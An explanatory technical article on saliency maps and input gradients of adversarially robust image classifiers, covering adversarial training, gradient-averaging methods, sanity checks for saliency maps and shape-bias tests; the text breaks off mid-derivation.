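# Input gradients and saliency maps of adversarially robust image classifiers

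## Input gradients, saliency maps and adversarial training

The input gradient of an image classifier is the derivative of one of the model's outputs, or of its training loss, with respect to every pixel of the image. It has one entry per pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture and look for the parts of the image that the classifier relies on. For an ordinary classifier, the picture is mostly speckle. Other classifiers are trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the model err. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed that the object tends to be recognisable in the input gradients of these classifiers. The clearer picture was a side effect, since the training aims only to keep predictions correct. It is a separate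 and harder question whether the picture also shows more accurately what the model uses.

### From a derivative to a picture

A classifier turns an image x into one score per class, called the logits z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the saliency map with a linear model. If the score of a class were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but in the neighbourhood of one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradient:

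$$z_k(x+\delta) \approx z_k(x) + \nabla_x z_k(x)\cdot\delta$$

Here δ is a small change to the image. A large entry in the gradient marks a pixel where a tiny change moves the score a lot. To make a picture, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three values at each pixel. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network. The maps were rough but carried information about location. Boxes drawn from them had a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network was trained only on class labels.

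The look of a saliency map also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, so the map may look almost black unless one caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile. They also warned about gradient × input, a popular variant that multiplies each gradient entry by the pixel's value. A sharp edge in the photograph can then create an edge in the map even where the gradient has none, and a pixel with value zero is always zero in the map.

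### Loss gradient and logit gradient

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a logit. Much of the work on robust models differentiates the training loss instead, and the two maps need not agree. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\right)\nabla_x z_k$$

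where the bracketed indicator is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the logit gradients, with a negative weight on the correct class and positive weights on its rivals. With two classes, the first of them correct, it reduces to

$$\nabla_x L = p_2\left(\nabla_x z_2 - \nabla_x z_1\right)$$

For example, a model might be undecided about a grey image of four pixels, so that p₂ = 0.5. If the gradient of z₁ is (−5, 3, −1, 4) and that of z₂ is (3, −1, 3, 2), the loss gradient is half their difference, (4, −2, 2, −1). The fourth pixel is the second brightest in the logit map for class 1 but the darkest in the loss map, because brightening that pixel in the image raises both scores and changes the difference between them little.

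The factor p₂ also scales the loss gradient. If the model were 99% sure of the correct class and the logit gradients stayed the same, every entry of the loss gradient would shrink by a factor of fifty, but the picture would look identical after rescaling. With more than two classes, changing the probabilities also changes how the logit gradients are mixed, so the picture itself can change.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, infer from this linear relation that most observations about one gradient should carry over to the other. This is a reasonable expectation for broad trends, but it can fail for single pixels, as the fourth pixel shows. They chose the loss gradient because it is generally perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. For example, with two classes, the boundary is where z₁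 equals z₂, and the loss gradient points along the steepest change in their difference.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

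The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make the loss small on the perturbed input. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, and the norm determines how that size is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε, so a large change at one pixel leaves less room for changes at the others.

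The four-pixel image shows the difference. Its pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the last column gives the increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | |
| Loss gradient | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 | |
| Worst ℓ∞ change, ε = 0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
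| Worst ℓ2 change, ε = 0.06 | +0.048 | −0.024 | +0.024 | −0.012 | 0.30 |

Both changes have a Euclidean length of 0.06. The ℓ∞ adversary changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, using only the signs of the gradient. The ℓ2 adversary moves along the gradient, so it changes pixels most where the gradient is large. The predicted rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is 9 for the ℓ∞ adversary (the sum of the absolute values) and 5 for the ℓ2 adversary (the Euclidean length).

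A single step of the ℓ∞ kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It would solve the inner problem exactly if the loss were linear within the budget. Since it isn't, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, the first pixel of the example could rise from 0.50 to 0.53 in three steps. A fourth upward step would take it to 0.54, and the projection would return it to 0.53. Mądry and colleagues began each search at a random point within the budget. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small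 colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

There is no proof that PGD finds the worst perturbation, but there is empirical support for using it. PGD searches from 100,000 random starting points around a single image ended at many different points with very similar losses. Training on FGSM examples alone worked badly at large perturbation budgets because the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and remained vulnerable to PGD.

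Adversarial training gives real but partial protection. On MNIST, a standard network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM, while the robust network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, the robust network scored 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for a standard network, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. "Robust" in this literature therefore means having some degree of resistance to perturbations up to a stated size, and two robust models can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks.

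The inner loop of adversarial training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find directions in which the loss rises. Each training step then changes the weights so that the loss rises less in those directions. This matters for saliency maps because a loss-gradient map of the trained model shows the same quantity that training modified.

### Why a standard model's gradient looks noisy

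Most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which alternate linear filters with the ReLU, a nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a network is piecewise linear. The space of possible images divides into many small regions, and the gradient of a logit is constant within each one. The gradient can jump at the border between regions because some ReLU switches on or off there, which opens or closes a set of paths from the pixels to the logit.

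Smilkov and colleagues moved from one image to another along a line so short that a person could not tell the end points apart. The model classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivative with respect to a single pixel varied widely, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. They conjectured that these fluctuations are linked to the speckle.

A second cause of the speckle is the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that one position and zero to its neighbours. Average-pooling spreads it evenly. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much of the gradient consists of fine, rapidly alternating detail in ResNet50, a common convolutional network. The amount jumped at each max-pooling layer,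 a checkerboard pattern appeared, and average-pooling reduced it. They also name striding, in which a filter skips positions, as a source. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so at least part of the speckle comes from the architecture rather than from training. Architecture can't be the only cause, though. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept its max-pooling layers under adversarial training, so any change in its gradient had to come from the weights.

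The evidence is mixed on whether the speckle in input gradients is meaningful. Muzellec and colleagues removed the fine detail from the gradient and found that it still predicted the effect of a small change to the image almost as well, so they concluded that the detail is uninformative. Adversarial attacks suggest otherwise. The raw gradient is an exact derivative, and a step along its signs can greatly reduce a standard model's accuracy, so the model is sensitive in those directions even if they look meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to the model's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether such noise encodes real features or comes from the limits of the method.

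### Averaging the noise away

One response is to leave the model alone and average its gradients. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random Gaussian noise to the image, computes the map, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x+\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here M is the original map and σ is the noise level. Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with σ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. Averaging tends to cancel jumps that differ between noisy copies, leaving what the copies share. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the average estimates the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over noise. A clean SmoothGrad map therefore describes the smoothed model, and only indirectly the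 model that made the prediction. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the training images sharpened the maps, and that this effect added to SmoothGrad's, which was an early sign that the training procedure can clean up a gradient.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, normally a black image, to the image x, and the method multiplies the average gradient at each pixel by the change in that pixel:

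$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the model's output for the class in question, and α now marks the position along the path. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

Integrated gradients was designed to address saturation more than noise. Consider the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have raised the output. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions for all pixels sum to F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline at the start of the path. This property is called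 completeness. Averaging over the path also smooths some of the jumps in the gradient, but Smilkov and colleagues, who inspected 200 images, judged their own maps more coherent. Because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, some of the sharpness in its maps may come straight from the photograph, as with gradient × input.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Kim and colleagues stress the difference between plausible maps, which highlight what a person would expect, and faithful maps, which highlight what the model relies on. Readable gradients can't by themselves establish that robust models learn meaningful features, though earlier work had taken them as evidence of this.

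Guided backpropagation is the standard warning against judging saliency maps by their appearance. It computes an input gradient with one change to the backward pass. The ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at each ReLU wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the incoming gradient is negative, so only positive contributions pass through. The resulting maps are crisp, with clear outlines and little background, and they look like excellent explanations.

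Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation produces crisp maps. They first analyzed a small convolutional network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so has no sensible decision to explain. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image regardless of the class chosen, while the true gradient is random noise.

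At each patch of the image, only the filters that responded positively to it contribute. A random filter that responds positively to a patch points, on average, in the direction of that patch, so averaging many such filters redraws the patch. In the true gradient, each filter also carries a random weight from the layer above, which is positive as often as negative, so the contributions cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, which prevents this cancellation. Reconstruction is easier when the filters cover only a small patch. For 3 × 3 colour filters, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough for a close reconstruction.

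In a trained VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the filters let only some patches through, such as those with edges. The reconstruction is therefore partial, but it still barely depends on the network's decision. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, switching to a different class altered the true gradient map far more than the guided map. When a small perturbation made the network classify a panda as a "busby", the true gradient map changed markedly, while the guided map stayed almost the same. Nie and colleagues also replaced the weights of the final, fully connected layers with random numbers, which destroys the network's ability to name the class, and the guided map hardly changed.

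Sensitivity to the class is only a minimum requirement, so meeting it doesn't make the true gradient a good explanation. Guided backpropagation's failure is decisive, but it has limited bearing on robust models, because guided backpropagation modifies the backward pass, while adversarial training changes the model itself. A robust model's map is still its exact derivative, so a modified backward pass can't explain the clearer picture. The map's resemblance to the photograph still calls for suspicion, since it may arise because the model relies on those edges or for some reason that has little to do with the decision.

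## What the gradient pictures show

### Penalising the gradient directly

Adversarial training changes the input gradient indirectly. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing Their Input Gradients*, changed it directly, by adding the squared length of the loss gradient to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \left[ L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2 \right]$$

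The constant λ sets the trade-off between fitting the training labels and keeping the gradient small. For the four-pixel image used earlier, whose loss gradient is (4, −2, 2, −1), the penalty is 25λ, and halving every entry would cut it to 6.25λ. This objective doesn't include an adversary, but a network with small gradients also resists small ℓ2 perturbations, because the rise in loss they can cause is proportional to the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

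The penalty acts on the size of the gradient, but rescaling the picture hides that size. If the rescaled picture becomes clearer, the network must have reduced its sensitivity to some patterns of pixels more than to others.

Tsipras and colleagues cite Ross and Doshi-Velez's work as a precursor of their own, and report that the penalised networks had gradients that matched human perception better on digit and character recognition. Targeted adversarial examples, which an attacker builds to produce one particular wrong answer, also came to resemble the class the attacker was aiming for. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this second effect by showing people adversarial examples made against differently trained networks. The participants rated the mistakes of the gradient-penalised networks as more legitimate. This is only indirect evidence about saliency maps, because the participants rated altered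 images, not maps. But an attack follows the gradient, so the ratings suggest that the network had become sensitive to patterns that mean something to people.

### The pictures from adversarially trained networks

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks side by side for three datasets. One was Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet that they made because adversarial training on the full collection of more than a million photographs was too difficult and took too much computation. They merged some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and insect (eight according to their text, nine in their list) and dropped the rest. For each dataset, they trained one robust network against an ℓ∞ adversary and another against an ℓ2 adversary, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

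| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Small convolutional network | ResNet with 4 groups of 5 residual units | ResNet-50 |
| ε, ℓ∞ norm | 0.3 | 4/255 | 0.005 |
| ε, ℓ2 norm | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |
| Display | Blue for positive entries, red for negative | Clipped and rescaled | Clipped and rescaled |

The budgets for photographs are tiny. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 lets each pixel value change by little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Training against such small perturbations still made networks much more robust. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ network kept 57.8% accuracy under attack at its training budget, compared with 0.08% for the standard network. The training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.2% to 86.5%.

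The gradients of the standard networks showed no coherent pattern. Those of the robust networks followed features a person would pick out, such as the edges of the object, without SmoothGrad or any processing beyond scaling and clipping. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) has a similar comparison for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the standard network's map is noisy and the maps of networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations are sparse.

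Tsipras and colleagues also produced images by following the gradient for many steps. They ran PGD from a test image with a much larger perturbation limit than the one used in training (for Restricted ImageNet, an ℓ2 distance of 40 instead of 1). With a standard network, the result looked like the original plus noise, but with a robust network it took on visible characteristics of another class and could often pass for a member of it. The robust network's images are stronger evidence than a single gradient map because the prediction changed through alterations that a person can name. A map might trace an outline without showing what the network would classify as a different object.

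Their explanation is that people ignore small pixel changes, so training a network to ignore them too brings it closer to human vision. They use a toy problem, in which the robust classifier discards weak but useful features, to support the idea that the two kinds of network use different features. They also suggest that choosing the right set of training perturbations might be enough to produce readable gradients. They call their experiments on the gradient pictures "only exploratory" and ask for a deeper investigation.

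Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared many more networks. They trained eleven ResNet-18 networks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) and Caltech-256 (about 30,000 larger photographs in 257 categories). Nine were trained adversarially, with different budgets and attacks, one was trained in the standard way, and one was deliberately underfitted. The underfitted network was trained only on clean images but had roughly the same accuracy as the robust ones. This control matters because adversarial training lowers accuracy, and a clearer map might have been a side effect of learning less.

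Their maps were mostly SmoothGrad averages over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise at 10% of the pixel-value range. They differentiated the logarithm of the class probability, which for the correct class is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. The robust networks' maps were sparse and concentrated on object contours, while the standard and underfitted networks' maps were noisy. This difference remained when they changed the textures in the photograph or pushed its pixels almost to pure black and white. Plain gradient maps led them to the same conclusion but were noisier, especially for the standard and underfitted networks.

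Not every kind of adversarial training had this effect. Zhang and Zhu also trained a network against spatial distortions, which bend the image slightly instead of changing pixel values within a norm bound. This network was about as vulnerable to PGD as a standard network, and its maps looked different from those of the PGD-trained network. So the clear contours seem to depend on which perturbations the network learns to resist.

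### Selection and display

A figure with a handful of images may show only the best examples. Tsipras and colleagues partly address this with an appendix of ten randomly chosen images per dataset, where the contrast between the networks is still plain. However, they judge this contrast by eye, and ten images are too few to estimate how often the effect fails.

Each picture shows the gradient clipped at three standard deviations on either side of its mean and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the mean is close to zero, an entry of zero becomes mid-grey, an entry one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.67, and anything three or more standard deviations above it becomes 1. Like the cap that Smilkov and colleagues used, the clipping keeps a few extreme entries from setting the scale. Both networks' gradients went through the same procedure, so it can't have created the difference between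 their pictures on its own.

The choice of which output to differentiate can matter much more. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recalls a result of Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), who showed that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For logit gradients, it is easy to see how. Suppose someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so all the probabilities stay the same:

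$$\frac{e^{z_k(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}, \qquad \nabla_x\left(z_k+g\right) = \nabla_x z_k + \nabla_x g$$

But every logit gradient gains the term ∇g. In the four-pixel example, the logit gradients were (−5, 3, −1, 4) and (3, −1, 3, 2). Adding a function g with gradient (0, 0, 0, 20) to both logits would make the fourth pixel dominate both maps, while the loss gradient would still be (4, −2, 2, −1).

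*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist this sort of manipulation because the attack used in their training depends on their gradients. This argument holds for the loss gradient but not for the logit gradient. Adding g leaves the loss unchanged at every image, including perturbed ones, so the adversarial training objective does not favor one g over another. A network could therefore be perfectly robust and still have meaningless logit maps. Whether training ever produces such a network is a separate question. The problem does not affect the pictures from Tsipras and colleagues or from Zhang and Zhu, because both groups differentiated quantities in which g cancels.

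### The edge-detector objection

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network, training data or class labels, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps and often highlighted the parts of the photograph that seem relevant to the class. Someone who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network classified the photograph as a bird is therefore liable to mistake the outline for an explanation of the classification.

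The resemblance was greatest for guided backpropagation and its variants. But Adebayo and colleagues also showed how a true gradient can draw edges without any learning. Their example is a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter w across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel is then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

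where l is the network's output and a is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. Only the on–off pattern of the nine ReLUs around the pixel matters. In a uniform region all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same value, either zero or the sum of the filter's weights. Next to an edge some of them switch, the sum changes, and the edge appears in the map. Even a random filter does this. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may hold for networks with many layers, but they don't prove it.

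Architecture alone can't explain the recognisable gradients of robust models, because Tsipras and colleagues used the same architecture for their standard and robust networks, and only the robust ones had such gradients. But all convolutional networks may tend to produce gradients that trace edges, with noise hiding the edges in a standard network and adversarial training only removing the noise. The outlines would then be real features of the gradient, but a viewer could learn little from them about the class decision.

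Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In the parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that barely changes in either test can't be showing what the network learned about the classes.

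The plain gradient passed both tests and guided backpropagation failed. Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. Their maps still showed the shape of the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and ranking the pixels by absolute value gave an order similar to the original one. With signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An unsigned picture can therefore hide the fact that the signs, which indicate which pixels supported the class, have become arbitrary.

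SmoothGrad also passed these tests, which were part of the reason Zhang and Zhu chose their methods. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that as the weights become random, SmoothGrad acts as a noisy edge detector rather than producing pure noise. Some of the contours in a SmoothGrad map may therefore come from averaging and architecture. This makes Zhang and Zhu's plain-gradient maps better evidence than their SmoothGrad maps. The fact that SmoothGrad left their standard networks' maps noisy is also better evidence.

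Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests only on standard networks, but the result of the parameter test on a robust network is fairly predictable. A robust network with all its weights randomised is a random network, and Nie and colleagues found that the true gradient of a random convolutional network is noise. The outlines in a robust network's gradient must therefore depend on its weights. The label test would be more informative. If a network adversarially trained on shuffled labels still had gradients that traced the object, the outlines would come from resistance to perturbations rather than from information about the classes.

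Passing these tests would still be weak evidence that a map is faithful to the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the parameter test depends on the images. On tasks built from images with several objects, where only one determines the label, guided backpropagation passed too. The tests can detect a map that doesn't depend on the network, on at least some data, but a map that passes may still misrepresent the network.

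### Tests of shape without a map

Zhang and Zhu also altered test images in three ways and measured accuracy, without training any network on the altered versions. These tests are more persuasive than the gradient maps, because a picture of edges can be misleading. If robust networks really rely on the outlines in their maps, they should classify an image well when it loses its texture and badly when it loses its shape.

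*Stylising* repaints a photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces its textures and keeps the overall layout. *Saturation* pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1, which wipes out fine shading and keeps contours. A pixel with value v becomes

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. A slightly bright pixel with a value of 0.6 rises to 0.83 at p = 8 and to 0.998 at p = 1024. *Patch-shuffling* has the opposite effect. It cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random, which destroys the shape but keeps the texture inside each square.

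The table gives percent accuracy on Caltech-256. Accuracy on the altered images covers only those that the network classified correctly before the change.

| Test images | Standard | Underfitted | Robust (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3 | 69.0 | 66.4 |
| Stylised | 16.8 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Saturated, p = 1024 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 51.9 |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 58.1 |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 | 51.5 | 33.4 | 20.1 |

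The difference between the robust and standard networks was clearest on saturated images. On Tiny ImageNet, the robust network reached 34.0% accuracy on these images and the standard one 1.9%. The networks differed less on stylised Caltech-256 images, where all of them failed on most images and the best robust one reached only 22.5%. On stylised Tiny ImageNet images, the robust network reached 18.8% and the standard one 7.3%. Stronger adversarial training didn't always help. The network trained with ε = 1/255 did slightly better on stylised Caltech-256 images than the one trained with 8/255.

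The robust network did much worse than the standard network on shuffled images, so its advantage on other altered images isn't just a general ability to handle unusual ones. Lower overall accuracy explains part of the gap, since the underfitted network also lost ground, but not all of it. The robust network's advantage is specific to images that have lost texture. When Zhang and Zhu reduced saturation, which fades the picture towards grey, all the networks suffered to a similar degree.

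It is less certain that "shape" is the right word for what remains. Zhang and Zhu also filtered Caltech-256 images to keep either the coarse or the fine detail. An ℓ∞-trained network scored 71.1% with only coarse detail and 3.6% with only fine detail, while the standard network scored 15.8% and 16.5%. A network that relied on a blurry arrangement of colours would show the same pattern, and shuffling would hurt it just as much. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) makes this explanation less likely. It reports that robust networks beat their standard counterparts on stylised images, on pure black-and-white images and on silhouettes, which contain no texture.

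The shape tests are therefore evidence that the outlines in a robust network's gradient reflect something the network uses, since it depends on shape more than a standard network does. But these tests measure accuracy over a whole test set, while a saliency map is meant to explain the network's answer for one image. A map could trace the whole outline of a dog when the network had based its answer on the ears, and none of these experiments would reveal it.

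### Vision transformers and human perception

Nearly all these pictures come from convolutional networks, and the argument about edges depends on convolution. Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and exchange information between the patches over many layers. Robust vision transformers are now common, but most evidence about their gradients is indirect.

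*Mind the Detail* (2025), which presents a method for reconstructing medical scans, assumes this effect. The method needs meaningful gradients from an object detector built on a vision transformer, so it first adversarially fine-tunes the transformer with an ℓ2 budget of 10. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide broader support in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, which scores 38 models by how well edges in the gradient coincide with edges in the image. The models include a robust Swin-L (a kind of vision transformer) and several that process both images and text. The score ranked two models in the same order as their measured resistance to attacks in about 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The link between robustness and structured gradients therefore appears in a collection that goes well beyond small convolutional networks, but the 84% figure is an average over the whole collection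 and doesn't show how strong the link is for transformers alone.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* found a visible grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches in gradient-based maps from a standard vision transformer, and traced it to the step that converts patches into numbers. The paper applied the same procedure to two convolutional networks for comparison. A viewer could mistake the grid's borders for structure in the object, or overlook fine structure because of the grid.

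Tests that don't use gradients have given mixed results on the larger claim that robust networks see more like people do. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned several image encoders, including vision transformers, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Afterwards, the encoders better matched human judgments of which of two images is more similar to a third.

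Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tried a harder test on four robust ImageNet classifiers (two convolutional networks and two vision transformers). For each pair of classifiers, they generated images that the two confidently assigned to different classes, 1,008 images in all. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3%), whereas the majority choice of other participants matched them 85 to 87% of the time.

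The figure near 50% is less damning than it looks, because the two classifiers always disagreed about an image. Every human answer therefore matched exactly one of them, and their average agreement with people had to be 50%. People could still have consistently sided with one classifier, but they didn't. A fairer measure is how often participants agreed with 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They did so 67.3% of the time, and agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

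All of these classifiers were robust, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training makes a network's judgments more like people's than standard training does. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier study by Golan and co-workers (2020) that suggests it does. When a robust and a standard network disagreed about images made in a similar way from MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with the robust one.

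## Measuring how far the gradient resembles the image

Viewers can see that a robust network's gradient looks more like the photograph than a standard network's does, but they can't judge by eye how much more, or whether a slightly more robust network has a slightly clearer map. To answer this, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) measured how well the gradient matches the image in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Kim and colleagues instead measured whether following the gradient leads to something that still looks like an image.

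### Alignment in a linear classifier

Etmann and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an image x, written ρ(x), as the Euclidean length of the smallest change to x that alters the predicted class. This is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. The accuracy figures quoted so far are the share of images still classified correctly under perturbations up to a fixed size, whereas ρ is defined for each image and doesn't require the correct label.

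The simplest case is a classifier with two classes and one weight per pixel. It computes the score s(x) = w·x and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary consists of all images with w·x = 0, so it passes through the origin. A change δ reaches the boundary when w·δ = −w·x. A change of a given length moves the score most when it points along w, and it then moves the score by ‖w‖ times its length. The shortest route to the boundary therefore has length |w·x|/‖w‖. Since w is also the gradient of the score,

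$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla s(x)|}{\|\nabla s(x)\|} = \alpha(x)$$

The last quantity, the alignment α(x), is the length of the image multiplied by |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. It is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image, which makes the saliency map a copy of the image or its negative.

For example, an image might have two pixels with values (3, 4), and therefore a length of 5. Three classifiers with equally long gradients give very different results:

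| Weights | Inner product with image | Length of weights | Robustness and alignment | Nearest point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 5 | 5 | (0, 0) |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 4.8 | (−0.84, 1.12) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (3, 4) |

For the classifier with weights (3, 4), the smallest perturbation that brings the image to the decision boundary erases the whole image. With weights (4, −3), the image is already on the boundary, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can determine its class.

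Multiplying the weights by ten would not change these distances, because the score would grow along with the gradient. A linear classifier of this kind can become more robust at an image only by turning its gradient towards that image. But its gradient is the same for every image, so it can't align with all of them. The argument is more interesting for networks, and also harder to make, because a network's gradient differs from image to image.

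### Bias terms and ReLU networks

Most classifiers also add a constant, called a bias, so that s(x) = w·x + b. The distance to the boundary becomes |w·x + b|/‖w‖, but the gradient and the alignment stay the same. With weights (4, −3) and b = 10, the image (3, 4) is a distance of 2 from the boundary although its alignment is zero. With weights (3, 4) and b = −25, its alignment is 5 but it lies on the boundary. What remains of the equality is an upper bound:

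$$\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \frac{|b|}{\|w\|}$$

High robustness therefore forces high alignment only when the bias is small relative to the weights. High alignment doesn't guarantee robustness at all.

A ReLU network without biases behaves much like a linear classifier through the origin. Doubling every pixel value doubles every logit, and for a function with this property the logit equals the inner product of the image with its gradient. When the network has biases, Etmann and colleagues prove that each logit splits into two parts:

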